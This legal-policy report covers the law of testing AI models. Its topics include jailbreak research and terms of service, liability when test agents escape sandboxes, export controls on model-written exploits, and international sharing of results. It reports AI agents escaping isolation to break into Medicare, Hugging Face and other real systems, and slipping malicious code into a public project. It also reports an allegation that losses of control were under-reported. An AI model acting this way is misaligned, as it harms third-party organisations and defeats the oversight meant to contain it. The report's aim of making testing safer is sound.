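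Breaking the terms of service is probably not a crime in the United States. Since *Van Buren*, it has been hard to argue that a person with a valid account commits computer fraud by typing a forbidden question, although the court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. A researcher who is banned and opens another account under a false name faces more legal risk. Facebook sued a company that kept accessing its computers after Facebook had expressly revoked permission, and in 2016 a US appeals court held that the company had broken the CFAA.

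US copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and the software that runs a model may be such a work. It is doubtful whether a jailbreak counts, since a user who talks a model out of a refusal does not obviously gain access to any software. Breaking the encryption on a model file is much riskier. A court can award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

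Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from this ban. In October 2024, the Librarian refused one for research into the trustworthiness of AI models. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption from section 1201 would not remove. The refusal therefore did not establish that jailbreaking is illegal. Until the next exemptions, due in October 2027, the existing exemption for software security research may cover some AI work.

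Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they act in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. Companies could let universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter in March 2024.

The proposal extended the Justice Department's idea of good-faith security research to any unwanted model behaviour that a company's rules normally forbid. Its best argument is that uncertainty changes which problems researchers choose. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers picking harmless topics to avoid trouble and telling only a few close contacts about the flaws they find. Companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute because a company can favour people who agree with it.

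If universities vouched for researchers, companies could more easily tell them from criminals but, like the British scheme for testing illegal images, this would exclude many independent researchers. Anyone can appeal a ban, though the ban may interrupt their work for weeks.

Companies have since offered some of the measures proposed in the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid invited researchers to find jailbreaks, with rules that protect participants. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt.

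The EU's code of practice goes further, though it is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test released models under the code's conditions. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The US Congress does not appear to have passed anything comparable.

A developer cannot give permission on someone else's behalf. Anthropic could promise not to sue a researcher for jailbreaking Claude, but it could not authorize the researcher to use the jailbroken model to attack a hospital's computer systems.

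### When an agent enters somebody else's system

An AI agent cannot commit a crime, because the law does not treat it as a person. A human who deliberately uses one to break into a computer is as guilty as if she had typed the commands herself. It is much harder to identify who, if anyone, committed an offence when nobody intended the agent to access that computer.

Suppose an engineer in London tests an agent on a simulated network, and the agent gets out and copies files from a hospital in Leeds. The engineer intended access only to the simulation, which she was allowed to attack, so she has probably not committed the British offence. Prosecutors in the United States and Australia would also have difficulty proving intent. German law is a little stricter. If she thought the agent might well attack a stranger and accepted that, she could have the necessary intent. If she trusted the isolation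 to hold, she was at most negligent, and Germany does not punish negligent access.

Her position changes once she notices that the agent is inside a hospital's systems. If she then sends it another instruction, she is knowingly causing unauthorised access. If she only watches, prosecutors could rely on *R v Miller* (1983), in which the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who accidentally set fire to a mattress and then did nothing about it. Nobody appears to have tried that argument with an AI agent.

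The company is usually no easier to convict. Under Britain's new rule on senior managers, in section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, a company is liable only if a senior manager committed the offence. Under Australia's Criminal Code, courts can infer a company's guilty state of mind from a culture that tolerated lawbreaking, but an employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the act. "Agent" there means somebody who acts for the company in law, which presumably does not include software.

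In 122 test runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, including the attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Offering code to such a project is not obviously unauthorised access, because the project invites contributions from strangers. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had run on users' computers, a charge of unauthorised modification would have been more plausible, but prosecutors would still have had to show that a human had the necessary intent. AISI has no general exemption from the 1990 Act for testing.

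In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. If its staff believed the targets were simulated, they did not know the access was unauthorised, which would be a good answer to a charge under the British or Australian offences. That answer would be weaker the next time, because repeating a test without fixing a known weakness gives prosecutors evidence that the company foresaw the result.

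Civil claims depend less on intent. A hospital suing for negligence would have to show that the tester owed it a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused it a loss as a result. It could try suing the developer that supplied the model, the contractor that ran it, or both. A contract between those two can determine which of them finally pays, but it cannot stop the hospital from suing.

Even so, an injured organisation does not automatically win. American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, which may include most of the cost of investigating a break-in. The CFAA lets victims sue, but they must prove one of its offences, and they cannot use it to sue over negligent software design. In Australia, the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* notes that information about a data breach could support a claim for serious invasion of privacy,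 but that claim requires intention or recklessness. AISI found no harm from its own incident, so a claimant in that case would have little to recover.

### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

Australia set up a taskforce to examine the breach and consider whether anybody had committed an offence. Marles said the breach "definitely" raised that question, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

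No prosecution followed. In early November, the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

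*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report reposted by HeadTopics, states that the agent broke no current law. The police statement does not establish that, because nobody investigated the case it describes. Even so, no human intended the access, which is likely to be an obstacle to any charge.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to consider an offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. This approach suits escaped agents because liability depends on what the company did beforehand, so prosecutors do not need to find a guilty employee.

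The offence could lead developers to test less. But it could also encourage careful testing, because a company that released an untested agent would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps. The effect will depend largely on whether the law makes clear what counts as reasonable. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

The review also recommended compulsory reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome such a duty and acknowledged that reporting is currently voluntary, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics adds that companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to report before they know exactly what went wrong.

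### California's case against OpenAI

California chose a civil claim. In September, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about its safety. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Foreseeability helps a civil case about carelessness or unfair business practices, but it would not prove that anybody intended a crime.

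The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI can reply that developers discover dangerous behaviour through testing, but this argument is a better defence of testing in general than of a test with weak isolation.

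California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack, and nobody has confirmed 80 attacks.

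OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000, although the court could count misleading statements to the public separately. The state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct and an order changing how OpenAI tests its models. Of these remedies, the order would probably matter most to other developers, because Bonta could ask for the same terms from any company that tests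 in California.

Other states are also questioning OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model involved as "released" by OpenAI, whereas California's suit concerns internal testing. The difference matters legally because many product and consumer rules apply only once a company supplies something to the public.

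### What to settle before the first run

In the hypothetical case, the San Francisco developer, the London contractor and AISI should agree on a written list of every system the agents may interact with before they run any hacking tests. For each system, the list should give its owner, its country, the person who gave permission, the permitted dates and what the agents may do there. The cloud company needs its own entry. The agents may not interact with any system missing from the list, even if it is open to the public.

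The contractor should not rely on the developer's assurance that all this is in order. The 1990 Act applies to her wherever the target is. If she asks for the permissions and keeps copies, she also has evidence of what she believed when she started the test.

The agents should have no internet access unless the test cannot work without it. If an agent needs to look things up, a stored copy of the relevant pages is safer than the live sites. The contract should specify who sets up the isolation, who else checks it before the first run, and who watches the agents at night and over weekends.

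It should also require an automatic stop. California alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes during a training run on 20 September, but that people took another two hours to intervene, according to IBTimes UK. Whoever is on duty should be able to end a run without asking a manager, and the developer should agree in advance not to penalise anybody for a false alarm.

Breach notification needs a named person and a telephone number. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the email went to a mailbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

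The developer should therefore promise to telephone an affected organisation within 24 hours of finding a probable intrusion, and to follow up in writing as it learns more. The law may require less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and it counts loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or injury.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a report within 72, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). As introduced, the bill covered organisations such as data centres and essential services, so it might bind the victim but not the tester. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an October 2026 amendment about AI incidents, with details to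 follow in regulations. The parties should check the final text before relying on it.

In the first notice, the testers should tell the organisation when the agent entered, which systems it reached and whom to call, so that the organisation can protect itself. They can leave out working exploit code until somebody has checked the export rules. The testers should keep all their logs. They should not send the agent back to delete its files or log in themselves to inspect the damage, because either would be another entry without permission, this time an intentional one.

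## Passing software vulnerabilities and exploit code across borders

If a model finds a flaw in a company's software during a hacking test, the tester can usually warn the company without an export licence, even if the company is abroad. But the tester may need a licence to send the same material to someone who only wants to know how capable the model is. Where the company does business also matters, because a supplier in China must report the flaw to the state within two days, often before it has a fix.

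A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that uses the weakness, either to attack a system or to prove that an attack would work. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier about the vulnerability privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before anyone publishes the details. The rules on sharing vulnerabilities do not excuse a tester who found one by attacking a system without permission.

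### The Wassenaar controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an export-control agreement among 42 states, including the United States, Britain and most EU members. Its members agree on lists of military and dual-use items, and each writes the lists into its own law.

In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software". Roughly, this is software that hides from monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and then takes or changes data or makes the device run somebody else's instructions. The controls covered equipment and software specially designed to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and know-how for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

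The controls targeted spyware such as FinFisher. Just Security described how hard it was to write a rule that covered FinFisher but not vulnerability information or automatic updaters. The control on know-how particularly alarmed researchers. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* explains that this control would have covered proofs of concept (exploits written to show that a flaw is real) and automated vulnerability generators. A researcher in Boston might have needed a licence to show a supplier in Munich how to break into its product. The United States proposed adopting the controls in May 2015 and withdrew the proposal after almost 300 comments, a figure from BIS's final rule (BIS 2022).

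In 2017, the members narrowed the control on tools and excluded products that only provide basic software updates. They also exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", as BIS explained when it adopted the changes in 2021. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

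### How the US, Britain and the EU apply them

Under the American version, an exploit is not itself a controlled cybersecurity item, even if unpublished, according to BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). But unpublished know-how for developing one can be controlled. Attack code that a model wrote may therefore be easier to send abroad than the transcript in which the model worked out how to write it. Military exploits may fall under the stricter ITAR.

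Unless an exception applies, controlled items need a licence for every destination except Canada, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The main exception is License Exception ACE. The table is based on the August 2026 text of that exception, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, and on the separate exemption for know-how.

| Recipient | To fix a flaw or respond to an incident | For other lawful purposes |
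|---|---|---|
| Private company in Britain or Singapore; AISI | No licence | No licence |
| Private company in China | No licence | Licence, unless it is a bank, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary |
| Chinese government body, or a company acting for it | Licence for attack tools; know-how may be exempt if the body is coordinating the fix | Licence |

ACE also covers sharing with most foreign nationals inside the United States, including Chinese engineers who do not work for their government. A developer can therefore staff a hacking test much more easily than a biology test. ACE does not apply if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

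Britain and the EU use the Wassenaar wording in their own control lists, which do not list exploits as such and exempt know-how for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. They have no equivalent of ACE, so a sender who falls outside the exemption needs a general or individual licence. Because the exemption covers only know-how, a contractor sending a supplier the tool that delivers an exploit may need a licence even when she is helping to fix the flaw.

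BIS's guidance does not discuss AI models. A general-purpose model is probably not "specially designed" to create intrusion software, no matter how well it can do so. The answer is less clear for a model fine-tuned to write exploits and for the software that lets an agent launch them. The developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping both on its own servers, because BIS does not consider running penetration-testing software from an American server to be an export.

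### When the exploit is evidence

A report on a model's hacking ability may need to include working exploits as evidence. The disclosure exemption generally does not cover this use, because the recipient must be responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix, and the sender's purpose must be to get it fixed. Sending a transcript to the EU's AI Office so it can judge how dangerous a model is meets neither condition. BIS has said that the exemption also does not cover sharing vulnerability information for general research.

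The developer could argue that a model that will write the exploit has a vulnerability of its own, which the developer is responsible for fixing. This is a reasonable argument for sending the developer a transcript that shows how a tester got past the safeguards, but it does not support sending the transcript to a foreign regulator that cannot repair the model.

The gap matters little for most recipients under US law, because the ACE licence exception covers them whatever their purpose. It matters more for a contractor in London who wants to email the transcript to Brussels. She can send the scores and perhaps the exploit code, but should check for a general licence before sending a detailed explanation of how to build the exploit.

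She could also base the report on flaws that suppliers have fixed and publicly explained, since published know-how is not controlled. But the model's training data may include descriptions of those flaws, so the results would be weaker evidence that it can find new ones.

### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. They apply to companies that supply hardware or software in China, and The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* notes that this includes foreign companies operating there. A supplier must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days of discovering or learning of it. The supplier must describe the product and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do, according to the machine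 translation of the rules in Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022).

The text only encourages independent researchers to report to the state. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) suspect that reporting is compulsory in practice. They note that regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after it failed to report a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source library. A Chinese evaluator would be wise to assume that MIIT expects a report.

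Researchers also face limits on what they pass on:

- They may not publish a flaw before the supplier offers a fix, unless they consult the supplier and the authorities handle the early release.
- They may not publish or supply programs made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger network security. Cary and Del Rosso read this as a ban on releasing proofs of concept. The wording may be narrower, but a tester should not count on that.
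- They may not give an undisclosed flaw to anyone overseas except the product's supplier.

If a laboratory in Beijing tests an American model and the model finds a flaw in a German firewall, the laboratory is allowed to tell the German supplier, but not AISI or the American developer. The developer might therefore not see the best evidence of what its model can do until the flaw is public.

A researcher who refused to correct a violation faced a fine of CNY10,000 to CNY100,000, and a supplier faced one of CNY50,000 to CNY500,000 (Duan and Xie, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, 2021). China amended the parent law in October 2025, so these amounts may have changed (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

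The main objection to the rules is that reports can reach government hackers. Cary and Del Rosso found that MIIT must share the reports with China's national incident-response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The evidence that the ministry can see the reports is stronger than the evidence that it used any particular one. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rules took effect and called the rules a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft's assessment used less than a year of data.

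The rules did not immediately stop Chinese researchers from helping foreign suppliers. The Atlantic Council found no significant effect on reports for most of the software it studied. Microsoft was a possible exception, but reports to it credited to the Chinese company Qihoo 360 fell sharply in July 2020, before the rules existed. The Atlantic Council thinks the more likely cause was the American decision to put Qihoo on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American items. If so, Microsoft lost some of its best outside help because of an American trade restriction.

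### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's reporting duty is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, and severe incidents affecting the products' security. The duty covers connected hardware and software on the EU market, including products sold before that date. It applies to manufacturers of any size, inside or outside the EU, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

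European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines:

1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, it has a month after the second step.

The manufacturer submits a report through a single platform to a national incident-response team, which passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. The EU agency ENISA normally gets a copy at once. From 11 December 2027, the reporting duty will also apply to organisations that support open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

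A flaw that a model finds in a laboratory does not trigger the EU's reporting duty. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. The EU therefore mostly collects reports of flaws that attackers already know, whereas China also collects reports of flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

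An escaped agent is harder to classify. If it breaks into a real company through a firewall flaw, it has exploited the flaw without permission, but perhaps nobody involved was malicious. The break-in may better fit the definition of a severe incident. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026), an incident can qualify if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network, and the manufacturer must state whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act. If an agent slipped harmful code into a supplier's update system, the supplier would probably have to report it.

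The AI developer can also be a manufacturer. A coding app that customers download is a product under the Act, but a chatbot they use only through a browser is not.

### Hundreds of flaws at once

All these rules are easiest to apply when one person reports one flaw to one supplier. A model might find 300 possible flaws in the same product over a weekend. Somebody has to check that they are real before reporting them, because a supplier that receives 300 unverified reports may spend weeks on mistakes.

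Sending all 300 flaws at once has a further drawback if the supplier is in China. A supplier that can fix 20 a week needs 15 weeks for the whole batch, but China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) will have all 300 within two days. If the tester instead sends 20 a week, starting with the most dangerous, MIIT learns of each flaw only about a week before it is fixed. However, the supplier then doesn't learn of the last flaws for 14 weeks, and someone else with a similar model could find them in that time. Staggering makes sense for minor flaws, but the tester should immediately report any flaw that an attacker could easily find and use.

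### A flaw in a Chinese router

Suppose the London contractor in the hypothetical case buys a router made by a Chinese supplier that sells it in China and the EU. She tests it with the San Francisco developer's model, which runs on servers in California. The model finds a flaw and writes a working exploit. There is no sign that attackers know about either.

| Who | May, must or may not be told |
|---|---|
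| The router's supplier | The contractor may send the exploit and an explanation so that the supplier can fix the flaw, after checking the Entity List and sanctions |
| MIIT | The supplier must report the flaw within two days of learning of it; the contractor has no such duty |
| AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The contractor may tell them, since nothing leaves the country |
| The San Francisco developer | It may already have the transcript on its servers; the contractor may send her own analysis if the developer is coordinating the fix, and otherwise needs to check for a British general licence |
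| Network administrators who use the router | The contractor may tell them what they need to protect their systems |
| The EU's AI Office, or a colleague in Singapore | They may receive scores; an unpublished explanation of how to build the exploit may need a British licence |
| A researcher in Beijing with no part in the fix | May not receive controlled know-how without British and American licences |
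| An EU incident-response team and ENISA | The supplier must tell them only if attackers start exploiting the flaw or a severe incident occurs |

The first answer could change if the supplier is on the US Entity List. The contractor should treat the exploit as American because it came from an American model. A listed supplier may need a US licence to receive even code that is otherwise uncontrolled. Some entries have exceptions for security research, so she should read the supplier's entry before deciding that she can't send the exploit.

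The supplier's duty to tell MIIT does not by itself disqualify her report from the disclosure exemption, because she is still writing to the company responsible for the fix. She would have more trouble if she also sent an attack tool, or if a ministry official joined the call. BIS says a training session can require a licence if Chinese officials are expected to attend, even when the session is meant for a private company's defenders.

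She should still tell the supplier, because otherwise everyone who owns the router remains exposed. But if the fix takes 60 days, MIIT could know about the flaw for 58 days before it is fixed. She should therefore warn the National Cyber Security Centre and any large users she can identify no later than she tells the supplier. Her first message to the supplier should describe the flaw without including the exploit. She can send the exploit later if the supplier's engineers cannot reproduce the problem.

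## Exchanging results between institutes, companies and rival states

Evaluators share methods and scores much more readily than models' answers. An international network of allied institutes has run joint tests on fraud, leaks of private data and hacking, but not on weapons. Competing developers exchange jailbreaks under a private agreement. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither appears to have announced an exchange of test results by early December 2026.

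### Joint tests by allied institutes

AISI works with government testers from other countries in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In February 2025, nine members published a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders of the test, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants. The same nine published a test of AI agents that July. The United States helped found the network but is not listed as a participant in either test.

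The July exercise had two parts. The UK led the tests of hacking ability, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led the tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. In a typical task, an agent had to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

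Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the members divided the work on fraud and leaks:

1. They collected tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud.
2. The institutes translated the tasks and the simulated tools that went with them from English into eight languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.
3. Singapore ran every task on two models and sent out the results with a grading guide.
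4. Each institute graded the answers in one to three languages. Two further models graded them as well, so that the institutes could compare machine and human grading.

The larger model behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 per cent. In the February exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best rates reached about 99 per cent. Agents may well be less safe, but some of these failures were due to incompetence, since an agent that could not use its tools failed certain harmless tasks even if it had done nothing dangerous. Singapore also ran only 156 tasks per language, once each.

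The results on grading are more useful to institutes that want to exchange scores. The model graders disagreed with the humans in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. An institute that receives machine-graded scores from a partner should therefore ask how many of them a person checked.

Neither exercise covered biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Seah and colleagues explain that they chose fraud and leaks because these are common risks, so export law was not necessarily the reason. But the choice made the exercise much easier to run, since public tasks and simulated tools contain little that any country's export laws restrict.

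A biology test divided the same way would need licences at almost every step. If AISI wrote an unpublished answer key on listed pathogens, it could need British authorisation to email the key to Singapore. If Singapore then sent an American model's answers to Kenya for grading, that could be a re-export under US law.

### What institutes can promise in a memorandum

Institutes usually set out their cooperation in a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that is normally not legally binding. In April 2024, the American and British governments signed one under which their institutes would align their methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore exchanging staff. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Both tests covered biology and hacking.

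Two institutes can use a memorandum to name contacts, agree on a common method, and promise to store each other's material securely. Any export licence requirement still applies, because it comes from regulations that the signatories cannot waive, and only the licensing authority can grant a licence. An existing exception may cover the exchange, such as License Exception GOV for some biodefence work, but whether it applies depends on its own terms and not on the memorandum.

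Export controls also apply when institutes exchange staff. A British official who spends a year at the American institute is still a foreign national, so showing her controlled know-how there is a deemed export.

The developer's confidentiality terms also remain in force, because the developer has not signed the memorandum. If AISI promised the hypothetical San Francisco developer that it would not share transcripts, it cannot send them to Singapore just because the two institutes have agreed to cooperate. AISI should raise this with the developer before testing starts. The access agreement could let AISI give scores to any institute in the network, summaries to a few named institutes, and transcripts only with the developer's written consent.

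### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation set up by leading AI developers. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about the most serious risks of their models. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories:

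- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways of poisoning training data
- threats, including who is trying to break into or manipulate a model and how
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to act without human control.

A company may use what it receives only for safety and security. That includes designing evaluations and red-teaming exercises, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents.

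Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols under their information-sharing agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the agreement to work out how to handle biology and hacking prompts that have both good and bad uses. The Forum reports that this has made members' models safer, but it has not published the evidence, and outsiders cannot tell how much each company contributes. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

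In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that three members were also using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. This serves security in part, but it also protects the companies' business. An agreement on which customers to shut out would be harder to defend as safety work.

### What competitors may tell each other

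Export law also applies to the Forum's members. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an American member that emails it an unpublished method for making one of the two tightly controlled toxins needs a US licence. Members can avoid much of this licensing by sharing a jailbreak prompt without the answer it produced. The prompt usually contains little or no controlled know-how, and the receiving company can run it on its own model to see the output.

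Trade-secret law is easier to satisfy. American law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, so a company that told rivals about a new safeguard without conditions could lose protection. The written limits on use help prevent that. A member also has to leave out anyone else's secrets, such as the London contractor's unpublished questions.

Competition law is the least settled of the three. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks most safety cooperation would survive in court but that fear of legal action deters companies from trying it. He points out that when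 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released, and suggests this fear may have been the reason. That is possible, but few companies would show a rival an unreleased model even without this fear.

In December 2024, the agencies that enforce the Sherman Act withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less guidance. On 23 February 2026, they asked for public comment on possible replacements, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

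Some senators wanted to go further. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported their attempt in September. Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him and Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thought existing law adequate but offered to meet any developer with a concern.

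The officials are probably right about most exchanges of test results. In 2014 the same agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, and a jailbreak or a dangerous answer closely resembles that information. A 2015 statute also exempts the sharing of cyber threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes. That law has an expiry date, which Congress has had to extend, so a company should check that it is still in force. Neither the 2014 statement nor the statute covers an agreement about when to release a model or how fast to develop the next one.

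A test result can reveal a company's plans. If a developer reports that "this prompt gets past filters on toxin questions", a rival learns how to repair its own model. If the developer reports that "our next model failed the toxin test, so we will release it in March instead of January", the rival also learns how long it has to catch up. The developer should send the first message and leave out the second. For a larger joint project, it can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department gives its view of a specific proposal. A favourable review would not stop a private competitor from suing.

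### What a Chinese laboratory may send abroad

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing wants to tell AISI that a model gives real help with making a toxin. Several Chinese laws matter, besides the rules that limit what the laboratory can report about software vulnerabilities.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers matters of national security and national interest, including some science and technology, once an authorised body has classified them for a set period. A private laboratory's finding is therefore not automatically secret when it is produced, unlike nuclear weapons data in the United States, which can be. If the work is part of a state project, though, the laboratory may have to treat the results as classified, and the secrecy authorities decide doubtful cases.

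China's criminal law goes further and punishes giving foreigners "state secrets or intelligence". The country's highest court has interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that affect national security. The normal sentence is five to ten years in prison, but it can be life in especially serious cases. A researcher who is unsure whether a finding about weapons qualifies therefore has a strong reason not to share it with foreigners.

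Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the Chinese government's approval. The ban covers even harmless test scores, so whether a laboratory needs this approval depends on the recipient. AISI has no regulatory powers and would be hard to describe as a law-enforcement body. The EU's AI Office comes much closer because it can investigate developers and have them fined, and BIS is closer still because it investigates export crimes. A laboratory that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious.

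China also restricts technology exports, using a published catalogue of technologies that nobody may export and others that need a licence. In 2020 the government added several AI technologies, including speech technology and systems that recommend content to users. A score or a description of what the model did probably doesn't count as a technology under these rules. The laboratory's unpublished software for drawing out the model's abilities might, if it matches an entry. The rules would still apply if the laboratory gave the software away as part of a joint project, because they cover technical cooperation as well as sales.

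For a restricted technology, the Chinese authorities have up to 30 working days to approve the export in principle and another 15 to issue the licence once the parties have signed a contract. Together, these steps could take up to nine weeks. China has separate controls on dual-use biological know-how, so the laboratory would have to check those before describing how to make the toxin.

The safest thing to send AISI is therefore a general warning, cleared by the laboratory's lawyers, that the model helps with a certain kind of toxin. AISI could then run its own tests on the model.

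### What Americans may send to China

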